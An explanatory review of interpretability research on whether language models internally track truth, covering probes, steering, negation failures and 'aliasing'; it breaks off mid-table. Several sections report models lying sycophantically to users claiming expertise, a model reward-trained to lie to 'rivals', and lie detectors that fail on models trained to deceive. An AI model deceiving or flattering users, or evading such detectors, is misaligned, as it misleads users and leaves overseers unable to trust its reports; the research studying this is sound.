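# Whether language models internally assess the truth, sources and reasoning of the text they process

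## What is being asked, and how researchers look inside a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute what is likely to come next in a text. As they do this, they produce long lists of numbers. Experiments suggest that these numbers vary with whether a statement is true, how credible its source is and whether an argument holds. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what this shows. Models may be assessing the text they process, or they may only carry features that help predict text. It may also be that neither amounts to what a person does when judging a claim.

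A short argument about dogs helps to keep the properties in question apart:

> All canines are cats.
> All canines are dogs.
> So some dogs are cats.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use the argument about canines as an example of a valid argument with a false conclusion. If both premises were true and any canines existed, some dogs would have to be cats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. The argument about canines is unsound because its first premise is false. An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. For example, in "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs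 are canines", all three statements are true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

A source's reliability is how often its statements turn out to be true. A reliable zoology textbook may contain a misprint saying that some dogs are cats, and an unreliable website may correctly name the capital of France. Reliability therefore helps in judging how likely a statement is to be true but doesn't settle whether it is true, and it has no bearing on whether an argument is valid.

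These properties often occur together in ordinary text, so an experiment has to separate them. Bertolazzi and colleagues separated validity from truth using 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion, like the one above). The set covers all 64 types of syllogism, each with some conclusions that are true in the real world and some that are false, so nobody can tell whether an argument is valid from its conclusion alone.

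### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a string of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in" and "aardvark" a very low one. To produce a whole text, the program repeatedly picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again.

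Models acquire this ability in pre-training. The training program feeds the model the beginning of a passage, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The procedure does not label passages as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a model cannot track truth because it only predicts sequences. They point out that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product.

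Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind that raters prefer. Herrmann and Levinstein write that models thereby "get better at telling users what they want to hear", which may differ from the truth. Reasoning models go through another round of training, in which they learn to write out intermediate steps before answering.

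Between input and output lie the layers, often several dozen of them. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then does two things. Its attention component moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network of artificial neurons transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the step as an addition:

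new vector = old vector + output of attention + output of the small network

A model's activations are vectors, typically of thousands of numbers, with one vector for each token at each layer. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, so information from an early layer can persist into later ones.

A language model's activation at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada", the activation at "Chicago" cannot depend on the word "Canada", but the activation at the full stop can depend on the entire sentence, so researchers who want to know how a model handles a statement usually look at its last token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this choice by running a model on a prompt ending in a true statement about Toronto, saving the activations, and swapping them one at a time into a run on the same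 prompt with Chicago in Toronto's place. The swaps that shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE fell into three groups, located at the name of the city, at the end of the statement, and at the final position, where the model produces its answer. They considered the group at the end of the statement the most likely to contain information about its truth.

### Building a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To train one for truth, a researcher collects statements with known labels, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" (true) and "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" (false). The researcher then runs each statement through the model and saves the activation at the last token in a given layer. The probe receives only these activations and the labels, not the sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to judging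 from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

The plainest method takes the average activation of the true statements, μ₁, and subtracts the average activation of the false ones, μ₀:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The result, θ, is a direction that points from the false statements towards the true ones. If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, two true statements might give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two false ones (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (5, 2) for the true statements and (2, 3) for the false ones, and subtracting the second from the first gives θ = (3, −1). To score a statement, the probe multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in θ and adds the products. The true statements score 3×4 − 1×1 = 11 and 3×6 − 1×3 = 15, and the false ones score 1 and 5. The point midway between the two averages scores 8, which can serve as the cut-off. A new statement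 at (4, 3) scores 9, so the probe labels it true.

The other common method is logistic regression. Here a fitting procedure searches for weights w and a constant b such that

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes as close as possible to the labels, where x is the activation. The two methods can settle on different directions. If some other feature of the statements, say their topic, varies along a line that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference. Marks and Tegmark point out that this may help with sorting the statements while giving a worse estimate of the direction along which truth itself varies.

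Either method will return a direction for any two groups of sentences. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), for example, applies the difference of means to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The important test is the probe's accuracy on statements not used to fit it. Researchers commonly hold back a fifth of the data for this, but statements from the same template share more than their truth values. A harder test uses a new topic, such as fitting the probe on cities and then trying it on Spanish vocabulary. Negation is an even harder test. "Paris" and "France" often appear together in text, so a probe that detects close association instead of truth will do well on "Paris is in France" and badly on "Paris is not in France". Herrmann and Levinstein report that an early truth probe's accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent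 once they added negated sentences.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but nobody knows the best layer for a new model in advance. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a probe at every layer, picks the best one using one set of questions, and reports its scores on another, so that a layer that did well by chance on the first set doesn't inflate the reported scores.

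Many studies report AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two classes. Suppose that on a new topic the toy probe gives two true statements scores of 14 and 11, and two false ones 12 and 9. The old cut-off of 8 would label all four true. AUROC ignores the cut-off and measures the share of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. Here that is three out of four, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones, as can happen when a probe for close association is applied to negated sentences. AUROC is useful when one class is much larger than the other. In an experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), only 17 percent of one model's activations, on average, belonged to the class of interest. A probe that always answered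 "no" would have been right 83 percent of the time, but its AUROC would have been 0.5.

Even a good score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Barez and colleagues describe retraining the probe on the same statements with random labels. If it does nearly as well, its success is little evidence about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and a ceiling, the highest score that the full input could support. In one small model for which Garg could calculate both, a change in the data lowered the probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so most of the decline came from the data and not from the model's activations.

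### Steering

A probe only reads. To find out whether a direction matters to the model's output, researchers add it to the activations while the model is running:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the change. In the toy example, with α = 1, adding (3, −1) to the average false statement at (2, 3) gives (5, 2), the average true statement. If the model's computation depends on this direction, its output should now treat the false statement as true.

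Marks and Tegmark tried this with prompts that ask the model to judge a Spanish translation TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to the model's activations at the end of a false statement and measured how far the answer moved towards the model's usual answer for true statements, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). In LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, a difference-of-means direction learned from statements about cities scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well.

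Successful steering is evidence that a direction influences the output, but it does not explain how the model normally produces its answer. Barez and colleagues warn that steering along one direction can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A direction that works for one task may also fail on another.

### Encoding, use and stance

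A successful probe is not enough to show that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a very small network that adds three numbers. For the input 2, 3 and 4, one internal unit holds 2 + 3 = 5, another holds the full sum, 9, and another holds 4. The output depends only on the unit with the full sum. A probe on the first unit recovers the partial sum perfectly, yet the answer would still be 9 if that unit were overwritten with any other number.

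Something similar happens in real models, though less cleanly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by how strongly the probe's direction lines up with them and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Twelve features were in the top hundred on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Removing shared features changed the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6 percent, and removing random features changed it on 1 percent. The probe had therefore found part of what drives the answer, but most of what it read had little effect.

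Barez and colleagues treat a probe result as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the model. A negative result does not rule out the hypothesis, because a model can hold the same information in several places, and removing one copy may change nothing.

A model encodes a property if someone can read that property from its activations, and uses the property if it affects what the model does. The term "truth signal" refers to what a probe for truth reads, which may be truth itself or a close correlate. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria from Harding that make the same distinction between encoding and use: the activations bear information about a property, and the system uses that information to perform its task.

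A model takes an evaluative stance when it accepts or rejects a validity claim, or suspends judgment on it, in the light of reasons, and can answer for that position. "Validity claim" is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's term for a speaker's implicit claim that what they say is true, right or sincere. The term is unrelated to the logical validity of the argument about canines.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the example of a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. If the thermometer is connected to a boiler, that information also helps control the boiler, but the system still has no position on whether the room is cold. A model processing "Some dogs are cats" would encode that the sentence is false if a truth probe gave it a low score, and would use that information if its reply changed when an experimenter shifted the score. To take a stance, the model would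 have to reject the sentence for a reason, and defend or withdraw that rejection when given a reason against it.

Three interpretations of the experiments differ on which of these levels the evidence supports and on whether assessment requires the highest one.

One view is that language models register whether a statement is true, whether its source is credible and whether an argument holds, and that these assessments shape their output. On this view, it is no objection that models were trained to predict text, because tracking the truth may help them predict well.

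A rival view is that the signals exist but are features useful for prediction, much like topic or style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that such features could arise because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that registers one falsehood can better predict what comes next.

The remaining view draws on Habermas, who held that nobody can understand reasons without judging them. On this view, a system takes a stance on a claim only if it can answer for its reasons, even if researchers have firmly established that it encodes or uses information about the claim.

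## The case that models track whether statements are true

A chatbot's answers are a poor guide to what the underlying model has learned. A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please raters may make errors the raters don't notice. The case that models track truth is that a model's activations separate true statements from false ones even when its answers are wrong, that they do so across unrelated topics, and that changing them changes what the model treats as true. The early experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used models far weaker than today's, but researchers in 2026 still disagree about how to interpret the results.

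### A truth signal found without labels

A probe trained on human labels may only learn to reproduce human opinion. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a probe to detect truth without labels marking which statements were true. They relied on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear yes-no question.

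Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", runs both versions through the model and saves the activations. One version is true and the other false, but they also differ in their last word. To remove the effect of the word itself, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A probe then turns each activation into a probability that the version is true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Since one version amounts to the negation of the other, the two probabilities should sum to one:

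p₊ + p₋ = 1

The fitting procedure looks for the direction with the lowest average penalty over many questions:

penalty = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

If a direction gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A direction that gives 0.5 for both is perfectly consistent but useless, and the second term raises its penalty to 0.25. To answer the question, the probe averages p₊ and 1 − p₋. For the first direction, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

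The condition doesn't determine which end of the direction represents truth. A probe that got every answer backwards would meet it equally well, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe with its answers as given and with them reversed, and kept the better result. They tested six models on ten sets of questions, which ranged from common-sense reasoning to whether a review is positive. When they left out one model that had already trained on most of these sets, the probes' average accuracy was 71.2 percent. The models' own answers reached 67.2 percent after a correction for any lean towards one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 percent.

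A four-point gain is modest. A more telling test placed several wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce more wrong answers. Most of the models did not follow the pattern, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the activations still separated right answers from wrong ones after the output had become less reliable.

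### Transfer, likelihood and steering

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a truth signal carries over between very different topics. They trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and matching "smaller than" statements, then applied them to statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, every type of probe they tried was more than 95 percent accurate. The signal was more general in the 70-billion-parameter model, where true and false statements of both kinds of comparison separated along a common direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the "smaller than" statements separated in the opposite direction to the "larger than" statements.

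Such probes detect more than the likelihood of the text, although models often give true sentences a high probability. Negated statements help distinguish truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the larger model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the probability of the text was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated versions. Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 texts that state no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on this set did well where truth and likelihood coincide and worse than chance where they conflict.

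Their steering results are less clear-cut. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction that largely turned false translations into true ones worked even better in reverse, scoring 0.97 on the same scale from 0 to 1 when subtracted from true translations. But the direction from the control set, a poor guide to truth, scored 0.70 for turning false into true and 0.54 for the reverse. Marks and Tegmark don't explain this result, but it may be because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish vocabulary used for this test.

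Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make a model's answers more truthful. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that scholars once thought the Earth was flat. Each layer's attention component contains several "heads", and Li and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each head in LLaMA-7B. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy. They report that probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. The comparison favors the probe, because it would be right half the time by guessing, while a model that has to write an answer would not.

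Li and colleagues then picked the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output towards truth at every token the model wrote. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Steering too hard made the model reply "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but is uninformative. The share of questions on which Alpaca gave a truthful answer more probability than the false ones rose only from 27.8 to 31.9 percent. In LLaMA-7B, the same steering added between 1.5 and 5 points on three other benchmarks. Steering therefore changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked true answers against false ones, so the large gain in the combined score is weak evidence that the model already had the right answers.

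### The problem of negation

A probe trained to detect truth can instead learn any property that accompanies truth in its training statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed how easily this happens. They rebuilt an early truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network trained on several topics and tested on another. Its accuracy fell sharply when they added negated sentences. On negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right only 37 to 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

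To test whether a lack of negated training examples explained that result, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still reached only 53 to 60 percent accuracy on the negated facts. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably detected a feature that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences, rather than truth itself.

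A related problem with the method of Burns and colleagues is that many properties besides truth satisfy its consistency condition, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out in their later work on standards for belief. One such property is being believed by most Westerners. Where opinion is settled, this property holds for either a sentence or its negation, but not both. A probe that found it would receive as low a penalty as one that found truth.

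Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a reply that explains why probes do worse than chance on negated statements. In their account truth varies along two directions. One is general. The other is sensitive to polarity, that is, to whether a statement is affirmative or negated, and it flips when a "not" enters the sentence. In symbols:

activation = average + τ × g + τ × p × s

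Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction is g, and the polarity-sensitive direction is s. Close association between words, such as "Paris" and "France", would behave like s.

As a toy example, let the average be (0, 0), g be (1, 0) and s be (0, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained only on the two affirmative statements below has the direction (2, 4), while one trained on all four statements has the direction (2, 0).

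| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score, affirmative training only | Score, training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Berlin is the capital of France | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mix of the two directions, s and g. It classifies affirmative statements correctly but ranks false negated statements above true ones. When the training data also includes negated statements, s cancels out and only g remains.

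The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built also accounts for polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the classifier fits one direction to the truth labels and another to the polarity labels, then computes a probability from each activation's position along the two. It classified simple statements with 94 percent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 percent accuracy.

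This account doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's second set of probes, which had trained on negated statements, still did so badly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the language model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in a series of increasingly capable models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient, but the trend is clear. When they replaced the model's trained parameters with random numbers, probes on one topic scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the signal themselves.

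The choice of layer may have mattered too. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only three of LLaMA-30B's 60 layers, all near the end, and in several later experiments truth was easiest to read from layers near the middle. Their result is still a good reason to distrust a probe nobody has tested on negation, but it is no longer good evidence that models lack a truth signal that also works for negated statements.

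### One kind of truth or several

Facts about cities and animals are a narrow sample of what can be true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, widened it to five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
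- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, for which the statements describe conduct that people generally regard as right or wrong, such as telling a jury the correct information.

They added two sets in which truth varies independently of the social situation. For the set on sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or mathematics question and recorded its answer. They then asked again with a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They matched each lie with a case that had the same question and user biography, but in which the user favoured a different answer and the model kept to its own.

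The other set, called expectation-inverted, puts true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods, a false statement counts as honest compliance and a true one as a lie.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth scored an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and also did well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on fiction could separate true from false definitions or ethical statements. This is much broader transfer than from cities to Spanish vocabulary.

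The same probes scored about 0.55, barely above chance, on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. True statements in the expectation-inverted set are labeled "lie", so a probe that tracked plain truth, whatever the instruction, would have scored near 0 on it. A probe that tracked the user's expectations would have scored near 1, so the observed score fits neither pattern. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which means it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

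Ying and colleagues argue that a model may have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one domain fails on others, because the probe may simply have missed it. A probe they trained on all the domains together did about as well on each one as the best probe for that domain. To find general directions, they fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction they found was between 85 and 100 percent accurate, depending on the domain. After they removed the general directions, probes could still find directions that worked well in a single domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. When they instead erased everything that predicted one kind of truth, the remaining probes kept working on some domains and failed on others. They hypothesize that the model has truth directions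 of every degree of generality.

They could predict which probes would transfer from the angle between their directions, once they measured the angle in a suitable way. The model's activations contain 8,192 numbers, but they vary along fewer than a hundred directions. An ordinary measure of the angle gives equal weight to the thousands of directions along which almost nothing changes. Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

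similarity of a and b = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the directions of the two probes and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how the activations vary. This similarity accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer scores, against 56 percent for the ordinary angle.

Fine-tuning seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In base models, which have only been pre-trained, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethical truth) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A probe meant to detect when a chatbot is flattering its users would therefore need to be trained on examples of flattery.

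The general direction did worse in the steering test than the domain-specific directions did on average. Ying and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering changed the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's. The domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5 percent more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it further. The general direction may have done badly partly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test covers only factual knowledge. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a blend that a probe can find but the model doesn't use,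 and that the model relies on the specific directions instead.

Even the helpful directions had little effect where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. They mostly strengthened correct answers in which it was already confident.

### Truth or the prescribed answer

Among ordinary factual statements, the true ones are also the ones a cooperative speaker ought to make, so a probe trained on such statements could be detecting either property. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing" and built a game to expose it.

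The prompt gives the model a secret, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on ally conversations with labels for truth therefore gets exactly the same training as one with labels for the prescribed answer, and comes out as the same probe. With a rival the two labels are always opposite, so that

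AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth, which means it scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer, the lie. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so whether a statement was true could still be read from them. Anyone who took the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth.

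The new probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the gain. Since the prompt states the secret, the probe may also have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model must work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The stated secret was readable by layer 4, so a copy of the prompt should have been readable much earlier than this.

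Aliasing has the same structure as the problem of negation, because in both cases truth coincides with another property in the training examples. That property is close association in affirmative statements and the prescribed answer in conversations with allies. The remedy is to train on examples where truth and the other property differ, which may be why the probes of Ying and colleagues recovered once their training data included sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. But this works only for properties that somebody has thought of and for which labelled examples exist. The possibility of aliasing also weakens the evidence from Marks and Tegmark's cities and translations, because their control rules out likely text as an explanation, but not what a cooperative speaker would say in that context.

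Some probes trained on allies did not follow the prescribed answer. Such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth in two models that had learned to give all rivals the same fixed reply. The training data do not determine whether a probe follows truth or the prescribed answer, and the result varies by model.

### Truth or the model's preferred answer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper doubt in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that probes for correctness follow the probability the model itself gives to an answer. They call all the continuations that give the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", that answer's "basin". The basin's "mass" is the total probability of those continuations.

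Models usually assign more probability to correct answers, so an experiment has to separate correctness from probability. Yu and colleagues trained one set of probes on pairs of answers in which the model strongly favoured the correct one, and another on pairs in which it strongly favoured the wrong one. In both cases, they labelled the correct answer "correct". They then used both sets of probes to choose answers to the same new questions. The baseline was to choose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Across four models and three sets of questions, the first set of probes always beat the baseline and the second always fell below it.

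They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, teaching them to rank the model's preferred answer higher. Even with no correct answers in their training data, the probes picked the correct answer 78 percent of the time on science questions put to Qwen2.5-7B, against 50 percent for the baseline. A probe can evidently score well on correctness by learning which answers the model prefers.

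Steering showed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues built a direction from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to the activations of a small Gemma model. The direction favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that their useful directions mainly strengthened correct answers the model was already confident about.

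Marks and Tegmark's control for likely text doesn't resolve this objection. "Paris is not in France" may be likely text, but a model asked whether it is true would probably answer "no". A probe could therefore pass the control by detecting the upcoming "no", without detecting truth in any further sense.

How much this weakens the case for tracking depends on what one hoped the probes would find. If a model assigns most of the probability to a wrong answer because it is mistaken, a good measure of its beliefs should reflect that mistake. On that reading, Yu and colleagues have shown that probes detect what the model takes to be true, which supports that case. But an answer can also be probable because people often repeat it or because the user wants to hear it. Burns and colleagues found that wrong examples made UnifiedQA's answers less accurate but not the probe's, which suggests that the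 activations can hold information separate from the answer the model is about to give. That result comes from a single model in a 2022 experiment and needs repeating on current models, controlling for the probability of each answer.

### Four standards for calling it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They conclude from the early probes that no single requirement is enough. Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy and Burns and colleagues on coherence, and both methods failed on negated sentences.

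Accuracy requires the representation to be right on questions the model should be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, rather than about monetary policy. The evidence for accuracy is strong, with AUROCs above 0.95 for all five kinds of truth. But on questions with settled answers, truth coincides with "accepted by scientists" or "easy to verify online". Marks and Tegmark admit that their statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe, and the definitions and textbook facts used since then have the same limitation.

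To be coherent, the representation must be logically consistent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also handle combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and give the same result when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Negation was the main failure in 2023, but it is mostly solved in larger models. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements also work on pairs joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though less well with "or" on half of the topics, so the standard is partly met. Giving probabilities that obey the rules of probability is a much stronger achievement than sorting true from false better than chance, which a representation could do while often contradicting itself.

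Uniformity is harder to judge. It requires the same direction, read the same way, to work across subjects, so that researchers can use it where nobody knows what the model believes. Ying and colleagues found directions that work in every domain they tried, but they found them by training on all of those domains. A probe trained on facts didn't work on sycophantic answers, and they warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly trained detector. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar limit. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models that had been trained to lie. A general direction therefore seems to exist, but researchers can't yet count on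 finding it from the cases they have.

To meet the last standard, use, a model must rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a person who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model should recommend the umbrella. If an experimenter shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend the newspaper instead. The representation would then be guiding a decision about something other than whether the statement is true.

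None of the steering experiments by Marks and Tegmark, Li and colleagues or Ying and colleagues goes that far. They test whether a model labels a statement TRUE or gives a correct answer, and even there the results are uneven. Marks and Tegmark obtained large effects, but a direction for likely text produced much of the same effect. Ying and colleagues' general direction made answers slightly worse. In Jayabahu's game, a probe read the secret perfectly from the model that lied to every rival, yet adding the probe's direction to the activations produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. Tiwari and colleagues also found that most of what one truth probe read had little effect on the model's answer. The directions that read truth best are often poor at changing what the model says, so the case for tracking is weakest on the standard of use.

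## The case that truth is tracked because it helps predict text

Pre-training doesn't label passages as true or false, so if models have an internal truth signal, something else in training must explain it. Proponents of the rival view argue that the signal arose because it helps predict the next token, and that it is therefore only an aid to prediction. The evidence that it arose this way is fairly good, though most of it comes from very small models. It would take further argument to show that the signal is only an aid to prediction.

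### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Ravfogel and colleagues' truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore give the second a higher probability than it would in an encyclopedia.

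To check whether falsehoods cluster, they used a collection of what they describe as news articles, with labels for whether each event mentioned in the text took place. They kept the 71,274 mentions whose label was certain, from 2,913 articles, and 2.09 percent of these were "certainly false". If such mentions fell at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certainly false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.090 percent, about twice as high.

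These labels, however, don't measure whether an author wrote something false. They come from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event from the text alone. They labelled an event "certainly false" if the text says it didn't happen. In "The army did not attack the city", the attack is certainly false, but the sentence may be true. If a conspiracy website confidently described invented events, they would all get the label "certainly true". The figures therefore show that denied events cluster, which could happen because some articles are about cancelled plans. It is still plausible that an author who is wrong about one thing is more often wrong about others, but these figures are poor evidence for it.

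### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues used an artificial world to work out how tracking truth helps predict text. Each text consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes are correct in a true text, while in a false text both are drawn at random from the full list of attributes, so either may be correct by chance.

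Suppose that 90 percent of texts are true and that there are ten possible attributes. A model that knows the capitals but ignores the first statement has to make the same prediction in every text. The second attribute is correct in all the true texts and in a tenth of the false ones:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

A model that checks the first statement can predict the second attribute better. If the first attribute is wrong, the text must be false, so all ten attributes are equally likely to come second. If the first attribute is correct, the probability that the text is true rises to 0.9 / 0.91, or about 0.989. The second attribute is then correct with a probability of about 0.99, which includes the small chance that the text is false but gives the correct attribute by luck.

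| What the model goes by | Correct second attribute | Each of the nine others |
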